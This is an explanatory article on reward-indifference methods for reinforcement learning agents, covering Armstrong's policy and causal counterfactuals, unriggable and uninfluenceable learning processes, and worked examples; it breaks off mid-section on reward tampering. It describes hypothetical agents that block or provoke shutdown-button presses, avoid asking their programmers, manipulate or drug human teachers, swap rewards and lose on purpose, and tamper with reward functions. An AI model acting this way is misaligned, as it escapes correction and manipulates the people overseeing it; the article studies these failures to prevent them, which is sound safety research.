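# Rewards tied to events an agent cannot influence: the policy counterfactual and the causal counterfactual

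## Why an agent interferes with the event that decides its reward

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that chooses its actions to maximize a numerical score, its reward, which its designers define in advance. Designers sometimes want the reward to depend on an event, so that the agent pursues one goal if a person presses a button, for example, and a different goal if nobody does. But if the agent can affect the event, and one outcome would bring more reward than the other, it has an incentive to cause that outcome. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described two ways to remove this incentive. The policy counterfactual replaces the event with what would have happened had the agent followed some fixed default policy. The causal counterfactual rewards the agent only in rare events that it cannot affect, and treats the original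 event as evidence about them.

Both constructions appear in Armstrong's *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017). The final version, from June 2018 and co-authored with Xavier O'Rourke, includes a robot example that is the easiest introduction to the problem.

### The wristband robot

The robot works at a concert where only adults may drink. For each customer, it first decides whether to hand over an "18 and over" wristband and later decides whether to serve a drink. Half the customers are of age. The robot can see only whether a customer looks old enough, and appearance is a correct guide two times out of three. It can give a wristband, withhold one, or ask for ID. Asking always reveals whether the customer is of age, but the robot loses 1 for doing it. After this first decision, there is a 1 in 100 chance that a human checks the customer's ID. If the robot got it wrong,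 the human corrects the wristband and the robot loses 1. When drinks are served, the robot earns 1 for serving somebody who wears a wristband and loses 1 for serving somebody who doesn't.

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe situations like this with a world model. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions and observations open to the agent, and probabilities for the starting state, for how each action changes the state, and for what the agent observes in each state. This is a partially observable Markov decision process without a reward function. Such a process is the standard model of an agent that sees only part of its surroundings. Leaving the reward out lets us compare what different rewards would make the agent do in the same world.

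A history is the sequence of observations and actions so far. A complete history runs to the last turn, which for one customer means five entries: how the customer looked, what the robot did about the band, whether the customer then had one, what the robot did about the drink, and whether the customer got it. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history. "Band everyone, then serve whoever has a band" is a policy, and so is "never do anything". Once we have a world model μ and a policy π, every complete history has a definite probability, and the expected reward is just the average:

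expected reward of π after history h = sum over complete histories k of μ(k | h, π) × R(k)

Here μ(k | h, π) is the probability that the history h is extended to the complete history k if the agent follows π, and R(k) is the reward for k. The agent looks for the policy that maximizes this sum.

An event X is represented by its indicator variable, I_X, which assigns to each complete history the probability that X happened given that history. If X is "the customer is wearing a band when the drinks come round", the value is always 0 or 1, because the robot can see the customer's wrist. If X is "the customer is of age", the value can lie strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose a customer looked old enough, got a band, and kept it without any correction. The probability that this customer is of age is 200/299, slightly above the 2/3 that looks alone would give, because an underage customer would have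 run a small risk of losing the band. The robot never learns anything more about the customer's age, so 200/299 is the value of the indicator on that history.

Before the history is complete, the agent can only use the expected value of I_X over the possible continuations, and this expected value can depend on the policy. For example, if the robot gives a band to a customer who looks underage, the customer still has it at the bar with probability 298/300, because the human takes it back only if the customer is underage (2/3) and the human checks (1/100). If the robot withholds the band, the probability is 1/300. The robot's choice therefore determines whether the expected value of the indicator is close to 0 or close to 1.

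The natural way to make a reward depend on an event is a compound reward, a sum of reward functions in which each is multiplied by the indicator variable of its event. With a single event that either happens or doesn't, this is:

R = I_X × R1 + (1 − I_X) × R0

If X happens, the agent gets R1. If it doesn't, the agent gets R0. If the history leaves X uncertain, the agent gets a mixture of the two, weighted by the probabilities. The formula extends to any number of mutually exclusive events, with one term for each. In the robot example, X is the event that the customer is wearing a band, R1 gives 1 for a drink served, and R0 gives −1.

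Here, X goes with R1 and not-X goes with R0. Armstrong and O'Rourke reverse these labels in places, including in their treatment of the robot. The causal counterfactual adds two rare events, Y1 and Y0, which stand in for X and not-X. Y1 goes with R1, and Y0 goes with R0.

### Two sensible rewards with a bad sum

The robot has two rewards. Under the wristband reward, it loses 1 for asking for ID and 1 for each correction, and gains nothing. The drinks reward is the compound reward just described. In Proposition 6, Armstrong and O'Rourke work out what the robot does with each reward alone and with their sum.

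Under the wristband reward, giving a band to a customer who looks old enough has an expected loss of 1/300, which is the 1/3 chance that the customer's looks are misleading times the 1/100 chance of a check. Withholding the band has an expected loss of 2/300. Asking for ID always loses 1, at least 150 times as much as either. For a customer who looks underage, the figures for giving and withholding swap. So the robot goes by looks and never asks for ID. It gets a third of its customers wrong, but its designers should have expected this behaviour, and presumably wanted it, because they set such a large penalty for asking.

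The drinks reward also works as intended, since a robot with this reward serves a customer if and only if the customer has a wristband. But this result covers only how the robot serves drinks. The reward is harmless if somebody else is in charge of the wristbands, but a robot that had only the drinks reward from its first turn would also have an incentive to hand them out.

Here nobody else is. By the time the robot gets to the drinks, whatever it lost over the wristbands is in the past, so it serves everyone with a band and nobody without. Looking ahead from its first turn, it can therefore count a customer with a band as worth 1 and a customer without one as worth nothing. The expected totals per customer, which follow from the numbers above, are these:

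| Customer looks | Robot's first action | Wristband reward alone | Both rewards together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old enough | Give band | −1/300 | 298/300 |
| Old enough | Withhold band | −2/300 | 0 |
| Old enough | Ask for ID | −1 | −1/3 |
| Underage | Give band | −2/300 | 296/300 |
| Underage | Withhold band | −1/300 | 0 |
| Underage | Ask for ID | −1 | −2/3 |

(The zeros come about because a human who corrects a missing band costs the robot 1 and then hands it a customer worth 1.)

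The robot expects more reward from giving the band in both cases. A robot that bands everyone is wrong about half its customers, and the human catches 1 customer in 200. The robot loses 1 for that customer, who gets no drink, and gains 1 for each of the others, so its expected reward is 199/200 − 1/200, or 0.99. If the robot judges by appearance instead, half its customers end up with bands and it loses 1/300 to corrections, for an expected reward of 149/300, a little under one half. The optimal robot bands everyone, then serves a drink to everyone who still has a band.

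On these numbers, the designers can't easily solve the problem by punishing mistakes more harshly. If the penalty for a correction stays at 1, the human has to check more than three in four customers before the robot stops banding people who look underage. If the human still checks 1 customer in 100, the penalty has to rise to about 249 before the robot asks people who look underage for ID instead of banding them. A designer who knew all the probabilities could work out the right penalty, but designers usually don't know them, which is one reason for having a human check at all.

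The designers thought of the band as a sign that the customer was of age, but the reward formula refers only to the band, which the robot controls. The robot has not misread the formula, and it has no false beliefs. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that it knows the true probabilities, and it uses them correctly. More intelligence would not help, because it would only make the robot better at getting bands onto customers' wrists.

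### When the event is a human decision

The same problem is much more worrying than in the concert example when X is a person's attempt to correct the agent or switch it off. Suppose pressing a button replaces the agent's ordinary reward with one that it earns by shutting down safely. If the agent expects more from the ordinary reward, it gains by keeping people away from the button, and if it expects more from the shutdown reward, it gains by getting somebody to press it, perhaps by behaving alarmingly.

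The designers of a button of this sort can't avoid the problem by choosing an event that the agent has no way to affect, because they want the human to react to what the agent does, as Armstrong pointed out in the 2017 draft. A person who pressed at random would leave the agent nothing to manipulate, but would also be useless as a safeguard. The general difficulty is to make the probability of a press depend on the agent's behaviour without giving the agent any reason to change its behaviour for the sake of the press.

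In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues treated this problem as part of a larger one. They called an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators step in to correct it, despite default incentives to resist, and they used the shutdown button as their test case. In *New paper* (2014), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of that work, they reported that no proposal they had examined met all their requirements. Arbital's online reference entry *Utility indifference* lists three requirements for such a switch: the AI should want to keep it working, should not want to prevent anyone from pressing it, and should not want to cause anyone to press it. Armstrong's two constructions are meant to meet the last two. These fall short of full corrigibility, because an indifferent agent has no reason to interfere but also no reason to help. Armstrong's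 paper ends with the hope that later research will get from indifference to corrigibility.

The event can also be the answer to a question, as in an example from Armstrong (2015), *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*. An agent is unsure whether it ought to value baking cakes or causing deaths, and gives each possibility a weight of one half. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmer which is right. Suppose it has already worked out that the programmer would say "cake". If it asks, all the weight moves to cake, it bakes one, and it scores 1. If it doesn't ask, the weights stay where they are, it causes three deaths, and it scores half of three, or 1.5, so it chooses not to ask. If cakes had been the easier option, the agent would have wanted to ask, and would have given up some reward to do so. Armstrong also lists subtler ways a capable agent could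 influence the people it learns from, such as asking leading questions or asking when they are tired.

This case resembles the wristband robot's, with a programmer's answer in place of the band. In both cases, the agent receives a signal that its designers meant as information about what it should do, but it can choose what the signal will be.

Researchers are still working on the shutdown case. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025) takes a different approach from Armstrong's and tests a reward function meant to train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. The tests use simple agents in small grid-like worlds that contain coins and a button that delays shutdown.

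### Where the two constructions came from

In Armstrong's first version of the idea, *Utility indifference* (2010), a person keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. But an AI that intends to defect will first make sure the detonator can't be used. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the outcome of a random event, such as a quantum measurement, and wiring the explosives so that this event very probably sets them off.

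A correction to its utility function makes the AI indifferent to the result of the measurement. Possible worlds that share the same history up to the measurement are split into a first group, where it comes out 1 (which very probably means an explosion), and a second group, where it comes out 0. If the AI's expected utility is 0 in the first group and 10 in the second, the modified utility function adds 10 to every world in the first group, so that the two groups have equal expected utility. In Armstrong's notation, the new utility in the first group is u − U(E1) + U(E0), where u is the old utility and U(E1) and U(E0) are its expected values in the two groups. The method is attractive because people can apply the correction without understanding what u rewards or defining "defection". Armstrong warned that an AI that rewrites itself might find ways to undermine the correction.

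This proposal combined a compensating payment with a random event, and later work developed the two separately. The 2017 paper kept the payment as the "corrective reward", used to move an agent smoothly from one goal to another. The random event led to the causal counterfactual. In the discussion of the post *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, Armstrong suggested sending a question-answering AI's answers through a process with a tiny chance of erasing them before anyone saw them, to make the AI indifferent to the effects of its answers. Jessica Taylor's *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* gave a cleaner version, in which a hidden three-sided die has a small chance of jamming the button, an equal chance of pressing it, and otherwise does nothing. The agent's utility counts only in the first two cases, where pushing on the button makes no difference. Armstrong's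 later catalogue of such proposals, *All the indifference designs*, describes a low-probability event of this kind as the original idea.

The policy counterfactual has a separate origin, in a scheme Armstrong called stratification, where the agent acts on the values it would have arrived at under some default behaviour. At first Armstrong took the default to be doing nothing, or perhaps the AI turning itself off. *Stratified learning and action* points out that it could equally be a policy of only learning about human values. The agent would then pursue whatever a pure learner would have concluded that people want, without having to be a pure learner itself.

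The 2017 paper put both constructions in a common mathematical setting. Each keeps the compound reward but replaces the events inside it, such as the wearing of a band, with "unriggable" events, whose expected probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows. With either construction, the wristband robot goes back to giving bands and drinks only to customers it believes to be of age.

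## What it means that an agent cannot influence an event

The wristband robot can all but decide whether a customer reaches the bar with a band, but nothing it does can change whether the customer is of age. Being of age is therefore an unriggable event, and wearing a band is not. In the formal definition that Armstrong and O'Rourke give, X is unriggable if

I_X^π(h) = I_X^π′(h) for every history h and all policies π and π′

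where I_X^π(h) is the expected value of the indicator variable for an agent that has seen h and follows π. An event that fails the test is riggable. The test applies after every history, so an event that the agent can tamper with only on its last turn is riggable too.

### Learning without steering

The probability of an unriggable event can still change as the agent learns. Take a customer who looks old enough, and who therefore has a 2/3 chance of being of age. If the robot asks for ID, this probability goes to 1 or to 0. If the robot gives a band, a human takes it back 1 time in 300, which shows that the customer is underage, and otherwise the probability creeps up to 200/299. If the robot withholds the band, a human hands one over 2 times in 300, which shows that the customer is of age, and otherwise the probability slips to 198/298. The robot learns a lot from asking and almost nothing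 from the other two actions, but the average is the same each time:

- Ask for ID: 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 2/3
- Give band: 299/300 × 200/299 + 1/300 × 0 = 2/3
- Withhold band: 298/300 × 198/298 + 2/300 × 1 = 2/3

Mathematicians call a sequence like this a martingale: its expected next value always equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. The property follows from the definition. Since the policy makes no difference to the expected value of the indicator, we can leave it out and write I_X(h). Suppose the agent now takes an action a and sees an observation o. If we average its new expectation over everything it might see, we get the expected value of the indicator for a policy that starts with a, and for an unriggable event this is the same I_X(h) as for any other policy. So for every action a:

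I_X(h) = sum over observations o of P(o | h, a) × I_X(hao)

With a riggable event, different actions have different averages, and the agent can pick the action whose average it likes best.

The idea comes from probability theory. If you expect news to make you more confident of a claim, you should be more confident now, so your expected future probability must equal your present one. In his 2015 paper on value selection, Armstrong applied the same condition to an agent's values and called it "conservation of expected ethics". Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter used a closely related condition in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Their agent learns what to value from a reward signal, and it considers only actions for which its expected future beliefs about the true utility function equal its present ones. It can still learn from the signal it receives, but it has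 no reason to tamper with it.

### Facts about the environment

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define a stronger property. They study agents that learn their reward function while already trying to maximize it. They define a learning process as a rule that gives each candidate reward function a probability after each complete history. With two candidates, this is the compound reward again, where the indicator variable I_X is the probability that R1 is the right one.

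They also split the agent's uncertainty about the world into a set of possible environments. An environment is a full account of how the world would respond to each action after each history. The agent has a prior probability for each environment and updates it by Bayes' rule. An event X is uninfluenceable if we can assign every environment e a number q(e), the probability of X in that environment, such that for every complete history k:

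I_X(k) = sum over environments e of q(e) × P(e | k)

The agent's actions do not appear in q. They can affect what the agent learns about its environment, but the environment alone determines whether X happens, or how likely it is.

Every uninfluenceable event is also unriggable. To see this, take the expected value of the indicator after a history h under a policy π, and put in the formula for I_X(k):

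sum over k of P(k | h, π) × [sum over e of q(e) × P(e | k)]
= sum over e of q(e) × [sum over k of P(k | h, π) × P(e | k)]
= sum over e of q(e) × P(e | h)

The last step uses the martingale property of beliefs about the environment. The agent's expected future probability for e equals its present probability, because no action can change which environment it has been in all along. The final expression does not contain the policy π, so the expected value is the same for every policy.

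### A child asks its parents

The main example in the 2020 paper is a child who doesn't know whether to pursue the reward for becoming a banker or the reward for becoming a doctor. The child asks one parent, and the answer settles the matter. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the child gets 10 if its reward turns out to be the banker reward and 1 if it turns out to be the doctor reward. (The paper also trains agents on a version of this example in a small grid.)

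There are four possible environments. Call them BB, BD, DB and DD, with the mother's answer first and the father's second. X is the event that the child hears "banker". The learning process is the same throughout, and all that varies is what the child believes about its parents beforehand:

| Child's prior | Chance of "banker" if it asks its mother | Chance of "banker" if it asks its father | X is |
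|---|---|---|---|
| BB and DD, 1/2 each | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four, 1/4 each | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| BD for certain | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

If the parents always agree, we can set q(BB) = 1 and q(DD) = 0. The right career is then a fact about the family, and the child discovers it by asking either parent.

If all four environments are equally likely, each parent says "banker" half the time, so the child's choice of which parent to ask doesn't change the probability of either reward. But no assignment of q is consistent with the learning process. If the child asks its mother and hears "banker", BB and BD remain, with equal probability, and the learning process assigns probability 1 to the banker reward. The average of q(BB) and q(BD) must therefore be 1, and since neither can be more than 1, q(BD) = 1. If the child instead asks its father and hears "doctor",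 BD and DD remain, and the process assigns probability 1 to the doctor reward. The average of q(BD) and q(DD) must then be 0, so q(BD) = 0, which contradicts the first result. The contradiction arises because the reward in BD depends on which parent the child asks, so the environment alone doesn't determine it.

The same argument works if BD has any probability above zero, so the event is uninfluenceable only if the child is certain that its parents agree. For the event to be unriggable requires only that BD and DB are equally likely, because the chance of hearing "banker" is P(BB) + P(BD) from the mother and P(BB) + P(DB) from the father.

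In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggested an analogy with the statistics of medical trials. An uninfluenceable learning process is like a treatment that has no effect on any patient. An unriggable one is like a treatment that has no effect on average, though it might still cure some patients and kill others. Asking the mother instead of the father changes the answer from doctor to banker in BD and from banker to doctor in DB, and the two changes cancel out.

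Under the third prior, nothing cancels because the child knows what each parent will say. It can therefore choose its career by choosing which parent to ask, and it asks its mother.

A riggable process is easy to design by accident. *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's introduction to the 2020 paper, describes an AI that wants to know whether people prefer cake or death, and can ask two guards, one who lies and one who tells the truth. Suppose the AI tries to work out which guard tells the truth, and will accept that guard's answer once it is 99% sure. If it has reached 98%, expects the honest guard to say "cake", and finds death easier to provide, it does best to stop investigating. Asking a guard at random and accepting the answer is less careful, and the AI may learn the opposite of the truth, but by Armstrong's standards it is a legitimate learning process.

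### Why no influence in expectation is too weak

A child who thinks all four environments are equally likely expects 5.5 from either parent, so the fact that X is influenceable matters only once one source of answers is easier to reach than another. In Armstrong's *Reward function learning: the learning process*, a robot has to find out whether to cook or wash. An adult knows which is wanted, but an infant, who answers at random, is closer. If the robot accepts the first answer it hears, and each person is equally likely to say either, the event is unriggable. The robot asks the infant because it saves a step.

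Some ways to keep an average constant are much worse. *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*, a short 2016 post by Armstrong, lists several for an AI that learns by asking people questions. The AI could build a machine that rewires people at random to give one answer or the other, or one that predicts people's answers and rewires them to give the opposite. If both answers were equally likely to begin with, they remain equally likely with either machine.

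Neither of these machines gets the AI any extra reward, so it may have no reason to build them, but the chess example in the 2020 paper shows that we can't count on this in general. A coin decides which side the agent plays. If it lands heads, the agent plays white and gets 1 if white wins. If it lands tails, the agent plays black and gets 1 if white doesn't win. Before the coin flip, the agent can take an action that swaps the two rewards but not the sides. Without the swap, it gets the white reward if the coin lands heads, and with the swap, it gets the white reward if the coin lands tails. The probability is 1/2 either way, so the reward is unriggable.

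But after the swap, the agent plays white when it is rewarded for a black win, and black when it is rewarded for a white win. Suppose it would win half its games if it tried, ignoring draws. Its expected reward is 1/2 without the swap, but with the swap it can resign on the first move and get 1. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to swap the rewards and then lose every game on purpose. The definition of unriggable misses this because it concerns only how likely each reward is on average, while the swap changes which reward goes with which side.

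Armstrong had already found a gap of this kind in 2015, in a variant of his cake-or-death problem. The agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, and will learn which is the easy one before it has to act. It gives cake and death a weight of one half each, so it plans to make three of whichever is easy, for an expected score of 1.5. If a reliable source is about to tell it that the right option is the hard one, it avoids listening, because it would then make one of the hard thing and score only 1. Yet cake and death are symmetrical here, and the expected weight on each stays at one half whether the agent listens or not.

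He proposed a stronger condition, that the expected weights must stay the same given any fact, as well as overall. The chess player violates this condition because, given that the coin lands heads, the swap moves the probability of the white reward from 1 to 0. The child in the second row of the table also violates it, given that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Armstrong wasn't sure how to build an agent that satisfied the stronger condition, or whether the condition was too strong to be useful. Uninfluenceability is the later, more workable version of the same idea. In *Uninfluenceable agents*, he described it as being unriggable given all the background information about the universe.

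### From unriggable back to uninfluenceable

Theorem 4 of the 2020 paper is a partial converse. Given any unriggable learning process, we can find a second learning process, with its own set of environments and its own prior, such that:

- after every history and action, the new prior gives every observation the same probability as the old one;
- after every complete history, the expected reward function is the same as before;
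- the new process is uninfluenceable.

The expected reward function is the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. It is the same for both processes, so agents with either process expect the same reward from any given policy and therefore behave the same way.

The child with four equally likely environments shows how this can be true in spite of the contradiction. Let the child's reward be twice the banker reward in BB, twice the doctor reward in DD, and zero in BD and DB. This reward depends only on the environment. If the child asks its mother and hears "banker", it is equally likely to be in BB or BD, so its expected reward function is the average of twice the banker reward and zero, which is the banker reward, as before. The contradiction relied on probabilities being at most 1. The theorem allows new reward functions outside the original pair, so that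 limit doesn't apply.

The general proof uses a different assignment. It starts from the child's initial mixture, half banker and half doctor, and adds the shift that the answer to each possible question would cause. The answer "banker" adds half the difference between the banker and doctor rewards, and "doctor" subtracts it. In BB, the two shifts add up, giving 3/2 of the banker reward minus 1/2 of the doctor reward. In BD and DB, they cancel. A child who asks its mother learns only one shift, and the other averages out to zero by the martingale property. This requires the answers to different questions to be independent, so the proof constructs a new prior under which they are.

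The theorem sometimes requires impossible environments. Suppose both parents write down their answers, and the child picks a parent and then sees both answers. If the child learns that its mother wrote "banker" and its father "doctor", it knows which of the four environments it is in, but its reward still depends on whom it picked. Armstrong and colleagues make the theorem hold here by adding twelve impossible environments, in which the child's choice changes what its parents have already written. They give each of the sixteen environments a probability of 1/16, which leaves what the child can expect to see unchanged.

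The theorem also applies to the chess reward, which is unriggable and so has an uninfluenceable equivalent. Behaviour is the same under both, so an agent with the equivalent reward also swaps its rewards and deliberately loses the game. Uninfluenceability is therefore a safeguard only if we would accept the set of environments as a description of the world.

Armstrong's 2021 post *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gives a practical reason to prefer uninfluenceability. A process that is unriggable but influenceable tends to become riggable when the agent learns something new. The child's second prior makes the event unriggable only because BD and DB are equally likely. Suppose the child reads its mother's diary and now thinks she is 90% likely to say "banker", while its father remains at 50%. The child expects a reward of 9.1 from asking its mother and 5.5 from asking its father,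 so the event is now riggable. By the strict definition, the event was never unriggable if the child might find the diary, because the test has to hold after every history, including those with a diary. So when designers prove that an event is unriggable, the proof covers only the sources of information they put in their model.

Armstrong contrasts this with a family haunted by a ghost. The ghost has its own opinion about the child's career, and takes possession of whichever parent the child asks. If the ghost is equally likely to favour either career, the child can expect exactly the same answers as before. But if it finds the ghost's diary, its expectations for both parents move together, and it still has nothing to gain by choosing one over the other. A common cause makes the two probabilities equal, so new evidence can't pull them apart. (Parents who agreed on an answer in advance would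 do just as well.)

### Giving up reward to change the reward

With a riggable process, an agent may do things that are bad by every standard it could end up with. Go back to the child who knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", and suppose that asking the mother now costs 1, whichever reward turns out to be right:

| Child asks | Score by the banker reward | Score by the doctor reward | Reward the child ends up with |
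|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | Banker, so 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | Doctor, so 1 |

Asking the father is better under both the banker reward and the doctor reward. The child asks its mother anyway, because 9 is more than 1, and would still ask her if the penalty for doing so were anything below 9. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, meaning that some other policy's worst possible result beats the best possible result of the agent's own policy under every reward function the process could settle on.

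In *Reward function learning: the learning process*, a robot does something similar with a lever that sets its reward to cooking or washing. It cooks two pizzas, then walks to the lever and sets it to cooking. The walk produces nothing, but setting the lever makes having cooked the pizzas the right choice under the robot's reward.

An agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. To prove this, we choose, for each reward function, a cut-off between the worst result of the better policy and the best result of the worse one. In the child's case, these could be 9.5 for the banker reward and 0.5 for the doctor reward. If the process is unriggable, both policies lead to the same expected mixture of reward functions, and so the same expected cut-off. The better policy's expected reward is above this number and the worse policy's is below it, so a reward maximizer won't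 choose the worse one. The child can choose the worse policy only because its two options lead to different cut-offs.

Not every riggable process leads to a sacrifice. Without the extra penalty, the child still asks its mother but loses no reward by doing so. Theorem 7 of the 2020 paper shows that avoiding a sacrifice in a riggable process depends on the particular reward functions. A process is riggable if and only if we can replace its reward functions with others, in a way that preserves mixtures, so that the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. Adding a penalty of 1 for asking the mother is one such replacement. These methods are for designers who don't fully understand their reward functions, so those designers can't count on having reward functions that avoid a sacrifice.

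### What uninfluenceability leaves open

An uninfluenceable process may learn the wrong fact about the environment, or learn nothing. Armstrong warned that "Find out what the adult wants and do the opposite" is uninfluenceable.

A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* called this line of mathematics most likely a dead end. The commenter describes an agent whose reward function counts how often its human teacher smiles and can never be replaced by another. The agent cannot influence which reward function it has, yet it has every reason to drug the teacher. The example is correct. I_X only determines which reward applies, so no condition on I_X could stop an agent from pursuing a bad R1 by bad means. But the property still works for a designer who has two acceptable rewards and needs the agent to leave the choice between them alone.

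A deeper objection is that the views an agent is meant to learn may not exist yet. In the discussion under *Uninfluenceable agents*, one commenter argued that people don't start out with settled views about the long-term future but construct them by reflection, so an agent that treated those views as already fixed would learn the wrong ones. Another replied that the views are already implicit in how a person's brain works. More recently, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) starts from the first commenter's view and models people whose reward functions change over time and respond to what the AI does. It finds that existing alignment techniques may give an AI systematic incentives to influence people in questionable ways.

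Whichever side is right, the agent's actions affect what people tell it. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To make a learning process uninfluenceable, designers have to define many details in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

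## Fixing the probability with a default policy

Most events that designers would like to use are riggable, because they involve people who react to what the agent does. The policy counterfactual avoids this problem by using what would have happened if the agent had followed a fixed default policy.

Armstrong and colleagues introduce the idea with an envelope. Suppose we tell a new agent to maximize the reward that somebody wrote down and put in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can find out what the reward is but can't change it. Now suppose we tell it to maximize whatever reward the envelope contains an hour from now. The agent has every incentive to write in a reward that is easy to earn. Finally, suppose we tell it to maximize the reward that the envelope would have contained an hour from now if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but it gains nothing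 by doing so, because its message is no evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

The counterfactual instruction gives the writer an extra hour to think and to take account of news, as long as the news doesn't come from the agent. The agent doesn't have to wait for the hour to pass if it can already tell what the writer will write, perhaps because the writer has told a friend. The agent can't gain by making the envelope's contents depend on luck. It might buy a lottery ticket and plan to write one reward in the envelope if it wins and another if it loses, so that the reward always suits its bank balance. But the ticket only affects what is actually in the envelope, and the agent's reward doesn't depend on that.

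### The formula

Armstrong and O'Rourke use a riggable event X, such as the wearing of a band, and a default policy π0 to construct a new event Y, the event that X would have happened under π0. Calculating Y's indicator variable takes two steps.

We start by working out, for every initial state s, how likely X would be if the world started in s and the agent followed the default policy to the end:

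q(s) = sum over complete histories k of μ(k | s, π0) × I_X(k)

Here μ(k | s, π0) is the probability of the complete history k when the world starts in s and the agent follows π0. The initial state s includes hidden facts, such as the customer's age or the opinions of the person with the envelope.

The agent usually can't tell which state the world started in, but its history is evidence. So we then average q(s) over the initial states, weighting each by its probability given the history h:

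I_Y(h) = sum over initial states s of P(s | h) × q(s)

P(s | h) comes from Bayes' rule: take the probability that s had at the start, multiply it by how likely s makes the observations in h given the actions in h, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. The agent's reward is the usual compound reward with Y in place of X:

R = I_Y × R1 + (1 − I_Y) × R0

The June 2018 version of the paper has a misprint in the sum over histories, which uses the agent's own policy π instead of the default policy π0. Implementing the formula as printed removes the whole benefit of the method, because q(s) is then the probability of X under π, and the agent can rig Y by planning to rig X.

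The default policy also has to run from the beginning. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) discuss related methods that penalize an agent for leaving the world in a different state from some baseline. Some use a baseline where the agent has done nothing since the start, and others use one where it has done nothing since its previous step. A policy counterfactual of the second kind would fail, because once the robot has put a band on a customer, the customer would still have it even if the robot did nothing from then on.

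### Why the new event is unriggable

Each q(s) is an average of numbers between 0 and 1, so q(s) and I_Y also lie between 0 and 1, which makes Y a valid event. Y is also uninfluenceable under the earlier definition, with initial states in place of environments, because each q(s) is a fixed number that depends on the default policy and not on the agent's own policy.

The earlier proof that every uninfluenceable event is unriggable therefore applies to Y. The agent cannot change the initial state, so after a history h the expected value of I_Y is the sum of P(s | h) × q(s) over the initial states s, whatever policy the agent follows.

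The proof holds for any default policy and any event X, even one the agent can easily manipulate. The value of I_Y depends on which chance events the designers put into the initial state and which they leave until later. However, Armstrong (2018) proved in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* that, for any finite number of turns, they can always move all the uncertainty to the initial state.

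Armstrong and colleagues extend the method to any number of candidate reward functions. For each environment, they calculate how likely the learning process would be to settle on each reward function under the default policy, then average over environments as before. This version fixes the problem with the chess player that swapped its rewards and lost on purpose. Suppose the default policy leaves the rewards alone and the result of the coin flip is a fact about the environment. If the coin lands heads, the agent plays white and gets the reward for a white win whether or not it has tried to swap, so it gains nothing by losing on purpose.

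The same paper gives a purely algebraic way to make a process unriggable that uses a default policy but no counterfactual. Whenever an action would shift the expected reward function, the method adds a correction that shifts it back. Suppose one action settles on R1, another lets a fair coin choose between R1 and R0, and the default is to settle on R1. Tossing the coin would change the expected reward function to half R1 and half R0, so the method adds ½(R1 − R0) to whichever reward the coin chooses, which brings the average back to R1.

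But if the coin flip selects R1, the agent's reward is 3/2 of R1 minus 1/2 of R0, so it gains by doing badly on R0. The policy counterfactual can't produce a reward like this, because I_Y always lies between 0 and 1. The agent's reward is therefore always a true mixture of the two original rewards, and in this example it is R1.

### Repairing the wristband robot

For the wristband robot, Armstrong and O'Rourke use "always check ID" as the default policy. Under this policy, all customers who are of age would reach the bar with a band, and nobody else would, so q is 1 for a customer who is of age and 0 for one who isn't. I_Y(h) is then the probability that the customer is of age, so the reward refers to age directly.

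If the robot gives a customer probability p of being of age, serving a drink is now worth p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. The robot therefore serves anyone it thinks more likely than not to be of age. For a customer who looks old enough, its options at the first step work out like this:

- **Give a band.** There is a 1/300 chance that a human takes the band back. The robot then loses 1, knows that the customer is underage, and refuses the drink. Otherwise p is 200/299 and serving is worth 101/299. The expected total is 299/300 × 101/299 − 1/300, or 100/300.
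- **Withhold the band.** There is a 2/300 chance that a human hands one over. The robot loses 1 but gets it back by serving somebody it now knows to be of age. Otherwise p is 198/298 and serving is worth 98/298, for an expected total of 98/300.
- **Ask for ID.** The robot loses 1 and serves the customer only if they are of age, for an expected total of −1 + 2/3, or −1/3.

Giving the band is best. It would still be best, at 99/300, if the robot served the drink even after a failed check. For a customer who looks underage, the totals are −2/300 for giving a band, 0 for withholding it and −2/3 for asking, so the robot withholds the band. It therefore gives bands and drinks only to people it believes to be of age.

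The robot still misjudges a third of its customers at the door because it still judges them by looks. But knowing a customer's age for certain is now worth an extra 1/3 in reward, so the robot would ask for ID if the penalty for asking were less than that. Under the original reward, it wouldn't ask even if there were no penalty, because the answer could only lose it a customer.

The default policy performs badly. A robot that followed it would have an expected reward of −1 from the wristbands, and would recover only half of that by serving everyone of age. This does no harm, because the robot uses the default policy only to define Y and never carries it out. Designers can so choose a default that would be far too slow or expensive to run, as long as the agent can work out what would have happened under it.

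### What the agent still has a reason to do

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies the same construction for an agent whose user can update its reward function. In its running example, the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a small grid. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the reward function. Two other squares let the agent itself flip the sign of the reward for rocks or diamonds.

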